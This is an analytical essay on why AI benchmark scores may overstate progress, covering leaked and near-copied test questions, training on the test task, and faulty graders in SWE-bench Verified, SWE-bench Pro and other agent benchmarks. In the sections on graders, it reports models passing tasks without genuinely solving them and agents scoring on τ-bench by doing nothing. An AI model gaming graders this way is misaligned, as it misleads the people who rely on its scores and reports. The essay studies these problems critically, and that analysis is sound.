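Developers who collect text from the web can pick up a benchmark's files from the site where its creators published them. Questions also spread through blog posts, teaching materials and worked solutions. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, add that the question-and-answer sets used for fine-tuning may include questions similar to a benchmark's, and that some developers may deliberately train on test questions to raise their scores. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family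 of open models, mentions synthetic data, which is text a language model has generated, sometimes from benchmark problems.

The marble problem from MATH could enter training data through a copy of the dataset, a forum thread where a student asks for help, or a synthetic set that changes Tom's marbles to Ana's beads.

Most developers try to remove test questions from their training data, usually by discarding any document that shares a long enough run of consecutive words with a test question. OpenAI used runs of 13 words for GPT-3, Anthropic used 20 for Claude Opus 4.5, and the K2-Horizon team used eight. Shorter runs catch more copies but also flag more documents that only share a common phrase with a question.

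These filters usually find little. *FLUX* (2026) describes a search of about 62 million documents, of which 117 matched a total of 322 MMLU questions, or about 2% of the benchmark. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) compares samples from four collections of training text with questions from 12 benchmarks. On nine of the benchmarks, fewer than 0.3% of the questions shared a 13-word run with any sample. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) reports that models trained with and without such a filter improved at about the same pace.

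These results are reassuring only about copies that keep the original wording. The K2-Horizon team acknowledges that its filter won't find paraphrased or translated questions. If the marble problem were rewritten to be about beads, it might not share any run of eight words with the original, but its answer would still be 7.

### The search of Olmo 3's training data

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for these reworded copies in the public training data of Olmo 3. They searched all the data from the later stages of training and a 1% sample of the text from pretraining, the first and longest stage.

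A training text is a semantic duplicate of a test question if the two share an algorithm or logic, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. For example, MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks, asks for a function that flattens a nested list, which would turn [1, [2, [3, 4]]] into [1, 2, 3, 4]. The benchmark's solution keeps a stack of unfinished lists and works through it. A search of training data found a function that does the same job by calling itself on each inner list. The two programs look different, but someone who knows either one can answer the question.

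The team searched for such pairs using a program that represents the meaning of each text as a list of numbers, and selected the training texts closest to each test question. They had Google's Gemini 3 Flash judge 100 close matches from each of five parts of the data, and a stronger Gemini model recheck the pairs it flagged. They found at least one duplicate for every MBPP task and for 75.9% of 468 problems from the programming-competition site CodeForces. They consider these figures lower bounds because they searched only part of the data and the judge missed some duplicates.

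The 100% figure is less alarming than it sounds. For example, one MBPP task asks for the volume of a sphere, and its duplicate is a short piece of code in another language that contains the formula. Any large collection of code will include something similar, and a programmer who had seen it would not be cheating by solving the task.

The judge also wrongly accepted about 5% of the MBPP pairs that the team had labeled as non-duplicates. At that rate, checking 100 unrelated texts per task would produce at least one false duplicate for 99% of tasks (1 − 0.95^100). The second check should have removed many of these errors. About 40% of the close MBPP matches counted as duplicates, far more than errors of this size could explain, so duplicates of MBPP tasks are clearly common, but it is less certain that every task has one.

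Of the CodeForces duplicates, 15.3% were nearly word for word, 9.9% were paraphrases in the same language, and 63.2% had a different problem statement but required the same algorithm. People who train for programming contests also practise on problems of this last kind. Such duplicates undermine a high score as evidence that a model can invent an algorithm, but they are ordinary preparation if the test is only meant to show that it can recognise which known algorithm to use.

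The best of the published filters, OpenAI's for GPT-4, removed only 6.52% of the duplicates for CodeForces and 0.27% of those for MBPP. All the filters together removed 10.87% and 0.57%, respectively. Olmo's developers had already filtered their data, so the duplicates that were easiest to catch were probably gone. Even so, a program that looks for matching text can't be expected to recognise two problems that need the same algorithm but describe different scenarios.

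The team also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a test made up of logic puzzles, in the data for the last stage of Olmo 3's training. Olmo's developers have since fixed the error. During that stage, the model's ZebraLogic score rose by only 4.5 points, from 28.4% to 32.9%, and some of that gain may have been real improvement. The score had risen more in the previous stage, from 18% to 28.4%, although the team found no copies in that stage's data.

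### Training on near-copies

Spiesberger and colleagues then measured how training on duplicates affects scores. They split each benchmark in half, trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, and tested it on the original questions from both halves and on a related test. They call it shallow generalization if the model improves on both halves but not on the related test, because it has become better at the benchmark but not at the broader skill.

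The table gives scores in per cent for duplicates that they had language models write.

| Benchmark | Before | Half with duplicates | Other half | Related test, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 66.0 | 85.8 | 86.2 | TrueDetective: 28.3, 29.3 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 36.9 | 39.2 | 36.2 | ARC-Challenge: 50.1, 49.3 |
| MBPP (Python tasks) | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | HumanEval: 55.3, 67.0 |

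In MuSR's murder mysteries, the model reads a long story and decides which of two suspects is the killer. Olmo 3's score rose by about 20 points on both halves, while its score on another set of mysteries, TrueDetective, barely changed. This fits shallow generalization, but TrueDetective may have been too hard to show any improvement, since Olmo 3 did little better on it than the 24% expected from guessing.

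The evidence that gains don't carry over to related tests is weak, as Spiesberger and colleagues partly acknowledge. ARC-Challenge consists of science questions, which have little to do with logic puzzles, and training on the ZebraLogic duplicates hardly helped even on ZebraLogic itself. HumanEval is a much closer match to the benchmark it was paired with, since both ask for short programs, and its score rose by 11.7 points.

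Some of the MuSR gain may also come from the quality of the worked solutions in the training examples. These were written by Claude Opus 4.5, which solves 91.6% of the mysteries. In a shorter run, Olmo 3 reached about 86% or 87% with these solutions but only about 82% with solutions by the weaker GPT-4.1 mini. Olmo 3 had apparently learned something about how to reason through a mystery, in addition to learning about these particular mysteries.

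A further experiment used fewer duplicates, at a rate based on Olmo 3's data. For a given MBPP task, about 40% of the closest 0.1% of texts were duplicates, which gives a rate of 4 in 10,000 (0.4 × 0.001). The data contained no duplicates of MuSR, so the team generated four for each of 125 mysteries and mixed these 500 into a set of 10,000 training examples. They trained Olmo 3 and two of Alibaba's Qwen models, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and tested them on 125 other mysteries.

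| Model | Clean data (%) | With duplicates (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0 | 62.4 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0 | 68.9 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3 | 74.7 | 11.4 |

The rate is realistic for any single question, at least one as common as a beginner's Python task. But the team duplicated all 125 mysteries at once, so murder mysteries made up 5% of the training examples. The models also went through the data ten times. After five passes, the duplicates had not helped Olmo 3 on the other mysteries. Part of its final lead over the model trained on clean data arose because that model's score fell from 57.4% to 51.0% between the fifth pass and the tenth.

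Frontier models are much larger than these and are trained on far more text, so the effect on them could be smaller or larger. Spiesberger and colleagues expect frontier models' training data to contain more near-copies, partly because developers now produce reworded text on purpose.

If near-copies can raise scores on questions that have no copies, retests on newly written questions, such as GSM1k, won't detect that gain. If Minerva had gained 10 or 11 points on MATH this way, it would explain 27% to 29% of the contestants' error. This is a guess about a different model and a different kind of test, but any such gain would be in addition to the inflation that a retest could detect.

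### How much does a leaked answer help?

Finding a question in the training data doesn't show that its presence raised the score, because the model might have answered correctly anyway. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) avoids this problem by using questions whose answers a model can't work out. Each of its 2,048 small programming tasks has a missing value, such as the cut-off in a filter, and four options for it, with the right one chosen arbitrarily. Singh trained two versions of each model and gave each version the answers to a different half of the tasks. Every task could then be used to compare a version that had seen the answer with one that had not.

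The models scored about 25% without the answers, as expected from guessing, and 3.2 to 10.7 points higher with them, depending on the model and the programming language. The gain was almost the same when Singh paraphrased the tasks, and still 2.8 to 5.6 points when the names of tables or data fields changed as well. Testing with reworded questions can therefore underestimate how much a leak raises scores.

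The direction of the effect is convincing, but its size depends on how the experiment was designed. Each record containing an answer appeared 32 times in training, and Singh then multiplied the effect of the training by between 0.28 and 0.44 to scale it down. Also, on an ordinary test, a leaked answer helps only if the model would otherwise have got the question wrong.

### Looking for memorised MMLU questions

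Reddy and Karmakar looked for signs that test questions had leaked into the training data of six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, without access to that data. They searched the web for the beginning of each of 513 MMLU questions. For 13.8% of them, the top results contained the correct answer and much of the question's wording.

Reddy and Karmakar estimated that leaks added about 4 points to MMLU scores. That would be 38% of the error in the contestants' forecast for 2022 and 17% of the error for 2023. But they calculated the 4 points by multiplying typical accuracy by the share of questions found online and by a fixed factor of 0.4, rather than by measuring how much the models had gained.

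They also hid part of each question and asked the models to fill it in. In one version, they blanked out a long word in the question. In the other, they hid one of the wrong options and told the model which option was right. They counted a question as memorised if the model supplied the exact word or at least half the words in the hidden option. By this standard, the average model had memorised 72.5% of the questions.

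This is much too high to take at face value. Anyone with medical training could complete "a man has low blood ___ after thyroid surgery" without having seen the question. Hidden options can be predictable too. If three options are "true, true", "true, false" and "false, true", the fourth is obviously "false, false". Reddy and Karmakar needed to run the same test on newly written questions to see how often models can fill the gaps without having memorised them. The models reproduced the hidden wrong option exactly in 14.2% of cases, which is better evidence of memorisation, though some of those could also be good guesses.

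DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, scored 29.2% on the original questions, barely better than guessing, and never supplied a missing word or option exactly. A mistake in collecting or marking its answers seems a more likely explanation than Reddy and Karmakar's, which is that the model had memorised the ideas in the questions but not the wording.

In the last experiment, rewording about 100 questions lowered the average score by 5.1 points. But GPT-4o, which wrote the new versions, scored 8.9 points higher on them. With so few questions, chance could account for much of the difference between models.

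### Comparing tasks with different exposure

If leaks drive progress, newer models should improve most on the tasks that have been most exposed. Turkel, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *OpenGameEval* with tasks in Roblox Studio, a program for making video games. In one task, a model has to make every light in a school start switched on. The researchers compared 46 tasks that had been public since October 2025 with 38 that they published in April 2026, mostly or entirely after the tested models' developers had gathered their training data. Only the April tasks had public solutions.

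 The point about timing is an inference from the dates of the tests, which ran from May to July 2026.

The two groups of tasks differ in difficulty, so Turkel and colleagues compared gains instead of scores. For each model family, they calculated how much more the newer models gained on the October tasks than on the April ones. The difference was 2.9 points for GPT, 0.7 for Claude, −1.6 for GLM and −5.8 for Gemini. The average was −1.0, with a 95% interval from −6.9 to 5.0, so there was no clear difference.

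This comparison could easily miss a real effect. The October tasks had been public for longer, but the April tasks came with solutions, so the two effects could cancel out. The test also can't detect leaks that helped older and newer models equally. With only four families, it could miss even a difference of several points.

### Can leaks explain the timing?

The MMLU questions and many of the MATH problems were online before models did well on them. As with the image tests, leaks that raise every model's score equally can't explain why forecasters were surprised. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) reports that the increase from leaks was largely uniform across 47 public models. Leaks could explain the surprise only if models had been trained on more of the questions by 2022 or had become better at using the leaked questions in their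 training data.

The training data of newer models may well contain more test questions and near-copies. Spiesberger and colleagues point out that training datasets have become thousands of times larger since 2020, and they suggest that an increase in near-copies explains part of the progress on reasoning tests. But they searched the data of only one model, so they couldn't measure any increase. A better approach would be to search the data of successive models and check whether scores rose most on the questions that had gained new copies.

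Minerva's extra training on mathematical text is the most obvious possible source of leaks on MATH. If leaks had supplied all 24.8 points of the gain from that training, they would explain 66% of the contestants' error. That assumption is extreme, because the same training also raised the model's score on university problems. The later gain from voting among 64 answers required no new training data, although voting could have helped the model select an answer it had only partly memorized.

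Models can also become better at using leaked questions. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which researchers added test questions to training data. Larger models made more use of the questions, as did models trained on them more often. But size doesn't explain the jumps in 2022, because Minerva was no larger than PaLM and Chinchilla was much smaller than Gopher.

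The signs of growing exposure are stronger in 2026. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that some public models that had not yet been fine-tuned were shown a few questions from a benchmark and wrote out others from the same test, complete with options and answers. That is a good reason to distrust some recent scores, but these models appeared about four years after Minerva and Chinchilla.

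## Training for a test and transfer to other tests

A model can do well on a test because it has practised that kind of question, even if none of the test's own questions leaked. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) calls this training on the test task and doesn't regard it as cheating. Some developers mix instructions and answers into their pretraining text. StableLM 2's developers rewrote part of theirs to look more like question answering, and the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their mix of training text partly by checking which mixes did best on benchmarks. Newly written copies of a test, such as GSM1k, can't detect this, because practice also helps with new questions of the same kind.

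### The same practice for every model

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 open models on MMLU and GSM8K. All were base models, meaning that their developers reported no fine-tuning. To compare older and newer models fairly, the team estimated each one's compute, the number of arithmetic operations in its training, as six times its parameters times its training tokens. They then fitted this equation:

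A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is accuracy, C is compute and r is the score from guessing. Models score r until log C passes threshold c, and then improve at rate α. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the rest, so θ is the newer models' average advantage at equal compute. The team chose that date because developers began to mention such practices in their reports around then, and moving it by a few months didn't change the findings.

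The newer models' advantage was over 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The team then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same material, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, and the newer models' advantage, θ, became small and statistically insignificant. There could still be a modest advantage that a sample of 56 models is too small to detect.

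They also created the advantage on purpose by fine-tuning copies of the older models. The copies outscored the originals by slightly more than the newer models had. The lead again disappeared when they fine-tuned both groups.

Another experiment changed only the format. ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (common-sense endings to short passages) don't normally show the model a list of options. Researchers instead use the model's probabilities to find which answer is the most likely continuation. Newer models had no clear advantage on either test in this format, but they had a large one when the team listed the options, as MMLU does. Their advantage on MMLU disappeared when the team scored it without listing the options. Leaked questions should have helped in both formats, so the newer models had probably improved at answering multiple-choice questions without gaining knowledge.

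Wang and Heckel (2026) point out in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* that the practice questions for MMLU mostly test reading comprehension. These questions can't have taught the older models much law or medicine, and this supports the same conclusion. GSM8K is harder to interpret, because 600,000 mathematics problems may teach mathematics as well as the format of the test. The newer models may really have been better at mathematics before the older ones caught up.

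### Sudden new abilities

The same team looked at emergence, in which models score no better than guessing until they reach a certain size and then improve sharply. Emergence could help explain why forecasters were surprised, since someone who had seen only models below that size would have no reason to expect a jump.

On MMLU, older models began to beat guessing at about 10^22 operations of training compute. After Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned them on 64,000 practice questions, the models began to beat guessing at about 6 × 10^20 operations, roughly 17 times less. A straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of compute explained 63% of the variation between models before this fine-tuning and 95% after it. Small models had apparently lacked practice with the format, so their scores didn't show a gradual improvement that forecasters could have extrapolated.

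Schaeffer and colleagues had attributed emergence to scoring answers only as right or wrong. But the jump on MMLU remained when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used a measure that accounts for the probability a model gives each option. Training models for the test made the jump more predictable without any change in the measure.

### One solved example and a vote

Giving every model the same practice requires suitable material, and the choice of material affects test scores. When Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one small model on 1,000 examples from each of four sources, its scores on a 500-problem sample of MATH differed by over 16 points depending on the source.

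They therefore replaced the practice set with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs. First, they rewarded the model for correct answers to a single solved problem. Then they had it answer each benchmark question 32 times and rewarded the answers that matched the most common one. The second step needs no answer key.

Before this alignment, versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned for reasoning beat the original model by an average of 27 points. After alignment, the gap almost vanished, though a DeepSeek model trained on a stronger model's answers kept its lead. In another comparison, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters went from 0.6% to 40.5% on the MATH sample, and its fine-tuned version's lead shrank from 49.4 points to 5.8.

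A score of 0.6% clearly didn't measure how much mathematics the Llama model knew. But the second step trains a model for 300 rounds on the benchmark's own questions, which may teach reasoning in the same way as the fine-tuning did. So although the original models caught up with little training, fine-tuning may still have taught the others something. Models that trained on half of the MATH sample did almost as well on the other half, so memorising particular questions doesn't explain the improvement. Some scores from before alignment also came from other teams' papers, so the testing conditions differed.

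Lack of practice can make a test look harder than it is. Wang and Heckel gave models hospital records and asked for a diagnosis. After alignment, the score of Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, rose from 21.9% to 42.3%, and two Qwen models did about as well as doctors given the same kind of task. Alignment can also fail, because it rewards agreement even when the common answer is wrong. Without the solved example, one model learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its answers.

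### Rare programming languages

If scores mostly reflect practice, models should do badly on tasks that nobody had a reason to practise. EsoLang-Bench, on which the best models solved every problem in Python but at most 11.2% in an obscure language, is meant to provide such tasks. Sharma and Chopra argue that developers have little reason to train models on languages with no commercial use. On the code-sharing site GitHub, they counted 684,596 projects labelled as Python and 11 labelled as Shakespeare, a language in which programs look like plays.

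A few months later, an experiment with four of the same five languages produced very different results. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested six coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs, on the same 80 problems. It left out Unlambda because Unlambda programs ran too slowly. In the earlier experiment, a model could see the results of its program and revise it up to five times. In the new one, agents could run code any number of times before submitting up to three solutions to hidden tests.

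In the earlier experiment, GPT-5.4 averaged 5% on these four languages when it could revise its programs. As an agent, it averaged 99.7%. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, with the languages ordered by how common they are on GitHub.

| Language | GitHub projects | GPT-5.4, up to five revisions | GPT-5.4 as agent | Sonnet 4.6 as agent | GPT-5.4 mini as agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
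| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2 | 98.8 | 15.0 | 6.3 |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 88.8 |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2 | 100 | 80.0 | 13.8 |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5 | 100 | 70.0 | 21.3 |

Since both experiments used GPT-5.4, new training data can't easily explain the improvement. For Brainfuck and Befunge-98, GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 often wrote Python programs to generate code in the unfamiliar language instead of writing it directly. They corrected those programs when the results were wrong. On one Brainfuck problem, Opus 4.6 first wrote 1,884 characters directly and failed the hidden tests. It then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 characters of Brainfuck, and passed.

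When Sharma and colleagues banned this method, GPT-5.4 went from solving 79 of the 80 Brainfuck problems to solving 29, and Opus 4.6 went from 64 to 27. Both still did much better than any model in the earlier experiment, so the freedom to run code must have helped in other ways too.

Weaker agents gained little from written advice to use the method. When the researchers gave them general-purpose code for building such generators, without any solutions, Sonnet 4.6 went from solving 12 Brainfuck problems to solving 64, and GPT-5.4 mini went from 5 to 53. Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model in the study, went only from 4 to 7. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini apparently had more trouble building the tools than coming up with the idea.

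### Is unfamiliar syntax a fair test?

Low scores on EsoLang-Bench may only show that the languages are awkward to program in. Brainfuck, for example, has eight commands, and the programmer has to track a position on a long strip of memory cells. Sharma and Chopra reply that difficulty alone shouldn't push models' scores close to zero, because models have won medals at the Mathematical Olympiad and helped with open research problems. They also note that models remain accurate in less common mainstream languages such as Rust.

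This reply isn't convincing, because finding a proof and keeping track of memory cells are different kinds of difficulty. The agents' results also count against rarity as the main obstacle. All six did better in Whitespace than in Brainfuck, which is 16 times as common on GitHub, and five of the six also did better in Shakespeare than in Brainfuck. Rarity may matter more when a model has few chances to run its code. In the earlier experiment, most failed Whitespace and Shakespeare programs broke the rules of the language, while failed Brainfuck programs more often ran but gave the wrong result.

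Sharma and Chopra accept that settling the question would require a controlled experiment. Researchers could invent a language and vary how much of it models see in training, while keeping its syntax equally complex.

The test is a fairer measure of how well an agent learns an unfamiliar tool. A person who had to produce Brainfuck would probably write a generator too. By that standard, the strongest agents transferred their Python skills successfully, although in the first results programming skill had seemed to barely transfer.

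The weaker agents fit the practice explanation better. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 76.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of fixing reported problems in Python projects. Opus 4.6 scored only slightly higher, at 79.6%. But on the rare languages, Kimi averaged 11.3%, compared with 86.9% for Opus 4.6. Judging from the SWE-bench scores alone, one would have greatly overestimated Kimi's ability to adapt.

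The agents' rankings on the popular tests still gave some indication of their rankings on the rare languages. Across the six agents, the rank correlation with the rare languages was 0.60 for SWE-bench Verified and 0.89 for Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at a computer's command line. Six agents are too few for a precise estimate, but the second figure suggests that skill with tools carries over to unfamiliar languages.

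### A common factor in many scores

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, as Zhu's correlations showed. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses this pattern to combine scores from 41 benchmarks into one number for each model. Epoch AI, the research organisation that produces the index, places models and benchmarks on the same scale, as a chess site can rate both players and puzzles. The models don't all need to take the same tests, because if model A beats model B on one test and B beats C on another, the index can still compare A with C.

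Epoch AI bases the method on item response theory, which education researchers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. In its usual form, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the slope, which controls how quickly scores rise. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 1, a model 2 units above the difficulty should score 88%, and one 4 units above it 98%. A computer finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores. The index therefore infers how hard each benchmark is from the results, and no one has to judge it.

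The units of the published index are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, so the 20-point gap doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable.

Leaked questions from one benchmark could hardly explain the rise in index scores. If the questions had leaked to every model, all scores on that benchmark would be higher, and the index would mostly rate it as easier. If they had leaked only to the newest models, those models would do better on it than their other results predict, but those other results would limit the effect on their index scores. The error would be larger for a model with few other results. Epoch AI also warns that highly specialised models can get low scores even if they are very capable in their own field, so practice at one kind of task isn't enough to get a top score.

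### Practice for every test at once

The index has no such protection if developers train for all the popular tests. Scores would rise together on most of the 41 benchmarks, and the index would go up as if the models had become more capable. Developers have a motive to do this because customers and journalists compare models by these scores. If Gemma's and Llama 3's developers chose training text that raised scores on several benchmarks, they could have done so without targeting any one of them.

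Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found effects like those on MMLU and GSM8K on five other benchmarks, including the hardest MATH problems, and in 36 models that developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions or chat. Training for tests can therefore raise many scores at once. It can also distort estimates of how quickly developers are improving their algorithms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, makes such an estimate using the same framework. If newer models get higher scores from the same compute because developers trained them more for the tests, the estimate would overstate the improvement in algorithms.

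Practice doesn't seem to be the main reason scores on different tests agree, though. If it were, the agreement should weaken once every model has had the same practice. Wang and Heckel found the opposite when they compared model rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, a multiple-choice mathematics test. The correlation rose from 0.58 to 0.91 after they aligned the models to each test. Unequal practice had apparently made the two tests look less related than they are. However, both test mathematics, so the result doesn't show that ability in mathematics carries over to law or programming.

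A stronger check would use a new kind of test, released after developers had finished training the models. If the index predicted the new scores well, practice on known tests would be a poor explanation for its rise. The tests in rare languages come close to this. Strong agents passed them, while weaker agents with similar SWE-bench scores did not. This suggests that some developers' scores depend more on practice than others'.

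### Does practice count as progress?

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare training on the test task to training at altitude for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage, and the organisers let everyone train that way. These runners were better prepared to race in Mexico City, but their results there would have been a less reliable guide to races at sea level.

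Whether practice makes a higher score misleading depends on what the model learned. If it only became better at choosing among four options, as the newer models apparently did on MMLU, the higher score overstates its gain in knowledge. If it learned to solve word problems by solving many others, as schoolchildren do, the higher score reflects a skill it gained. That skill may still be narrow. When researchers trained Olmo 3 on near-copies of test questions, it improved on one set of murder mysteries but hardly at all on another.

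Much of the progress also remains after the adjustment. Models trained with more compute still score higher after equal practice, and developers have used far more compute over time. The adjustment does shrink the improvement at a given level of compute. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured this improvement as the area between the best scores before November 2023 and the best scores overall, and the adjustment made it six times smaller. Some newer models also take less compute to run, even if they don't score higher. Llama 3 8B roughly matches Llama 2 70B, which needed similar compute to train but has nearly nine times as many parameters.

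If Hypermind's contestants didn't foresee the effect of practice, the 7-point advantage on MMLU would account for 30% of their 23-point miss in 2023. But GPT-4 was released before the cut-off date, so it may have gained more or less from practice than the later models did.

Extra training on mathematical text greatly improved Minerva's results on MATH and also helped it solve university problems, so at least some of the gain was probably a broader improvement in mathematics. The MATH results may therefore have surprised forecasters largely because they didn't expect a developer to teach a large model mathematics so soon, which could be true even if the test wasn't easy.

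## Faulty graders and rule-breaking solutions

Many newer benchmarks use a grading program instead of an answer key. The model works as an agent, using tools over many steps to repair a program or change a booking, and the grader then checks the result. Several results may be correct, so whoever writes the checks has to anticipate them. The grader passes wrong work if the checks cover too little, and it fails correct work if they require details that the task never mentioned.

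*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) gives a simple example of a grader that passes wrong answers. The question is "What is the capital of France?", and the program marks any answer containing the word "Paris" as correct, including "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is." It makes the same mistake every time, so running the test again won't reveal it.

### How SWE-bench works

Jimenez and colleagues released SWE-bench in 2023, when the best model solved about 2% of its problems. Each problem comes from a real bug report or feature request that a programmer has already resolved in one of 12 Python projects on GitHub. The model gets the report or request and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix.

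OpenAI explains that two sets of tests then grade the change. One set fails on the old code and passes with the programmer's fix, so it checks whether the model has solved the problem. The other passes both before and after the fix, so it checks whether the model has broken anything else. The model doesn't see the tests, and its change must pass all of them.

The tests came with the original fix and were written to check it, so a different fix that works just as well may fail them. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers on each, and remove those with unfair tests or vague descriptions. The 500 they kept became SWE-bench Verified.

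By February 2026 the best score on Verified was 80.9%. The early score of 2% isn't exactly comparable, because it was on the original problems, including the unfair ones. But even if the review had kept every problem that the 2023 model could solve, that model would have scored only about 7% on Verified (2% × 1,699/500).

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

Progress on Verified had slowed by then, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found that 59.4% of them had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve, even for an excellent programmer.

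In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description left out. One test called for a function named "get_annotation", so a working solution failed if it used another name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests also covered two other bugs that the original programmer had fixed at the same time. A further 5.1% had other faults.

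Unfair tests like these lower scores. The faulty problems make up about 16% of Verified, so a model that solved every problem except these would score about 84%. The best model was already close to that, which may be why progress had slowed.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that were hard for o3. That choice also made the audit likely to miss tests that accept wrong solutions, since those tests make a problem look solved. In an earlier study cited in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), Yu and colleagues looked for such tests and found that agents could pass 5.2% of the Verified problems without a correct fix.

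OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the description didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning included information about the setting from the project's later release notes. These 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, but not all of that is inflation. With fair tests, GPT-5.2 might have passed some of them without inside knowledge, and on those problems the leak only offset the effect of the unfair tests.

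To look for more leaks, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem over 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. GPT-5 had the answers, so OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much.

OpenAI concludes that higher scores on Verified increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark instead of better programming. This conclusion goes further than OpenAI's evidence, because OpenAI doesn't report how many problems had leaked or how many points the leaks added. Chance also matters when scores are this close. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) cites Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus's analysis of 60,000 attempts at Verified problems, in which scores varied by up to 6.0 points depending on which run the researchers picked, as much as the best score had risen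 in six months.

### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which uses longer tasks from a wider set of projects. On its 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. OpenAI researchers, helped by AI agents that could run the code, judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Software engineers, working five to a task, put the number at 249 (34.1%). Most of the faults fell into four categories, of which only one, weak tests, raises scores.

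| Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|
| Tests demand details that the description doesn't mention | Too low, because correct work fails |
| The description leaves out requirements that the tests check | Too low, because correct work fails |
| The description points to the wrong behaviour | Too low, because work that follows it fails |
| Tests check too little of the requested feature | Too high, because incomplete work passes |

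On 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the engineers' most common label was "weak tests", compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review. If the best model at the start of the eight months passed none of the tasks the engineers flagged, and the best model at the end passed all of them with faulty solutions, weak tests would explain 9.4 of the 57 points gained, or 16%.

By the engineers' count, about 25% of the tasks had the other faults, which should make correct work fail. A model that solved everything else would therefore score about 75%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed some of the supposedly broken tasks, perhaps by guessing the missing requirements or by having seen the solutions. The engineers may also have counted some sound tasks as broken.

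Some models had also passed tasks without solving them. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro for this reason, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. OpenAI's audit doesn't include an estimate of how many points models gained this way, so the false part of the rise could be larger than the 16%.

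### Ten agent benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues, including Steinhardt, audited ten popular agent benchmarks in 2025. They looked for tasks that an agent could pass without the intended skill or fail despite having it, and separately for graders that misjudged the result. Seven benchmarks had faulty tasks and seven had faulty graders. The table shows some of the errors, with a plus sign where scores were too high.

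| Benchmark | Agent's job | Fault | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline section | Handle customers' requests | Doing nothing counts as success on impossible requests | +38 |
| KernelBench | Write fast code for graphics chips | Tests use too narrow a range of inputs | +31 |
| WebArena | Carry out tasks on websites | The grader accepts some bad answers | +1.4 to +5.2 |
| OSWorld, Chrome section | Operate a web browser | Websites have changed since the benchmark's release | −28 |

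In τ-bench, 38% of the airline requests are impossible, such as changing a ticket that the rules don't allow anyone to change. The agent should refuse, so the grader checks that the booking records are unchanged. An agent that does nothing passes all of these tasks and scores 38%, while an agent using GPT-4o scored 35%.

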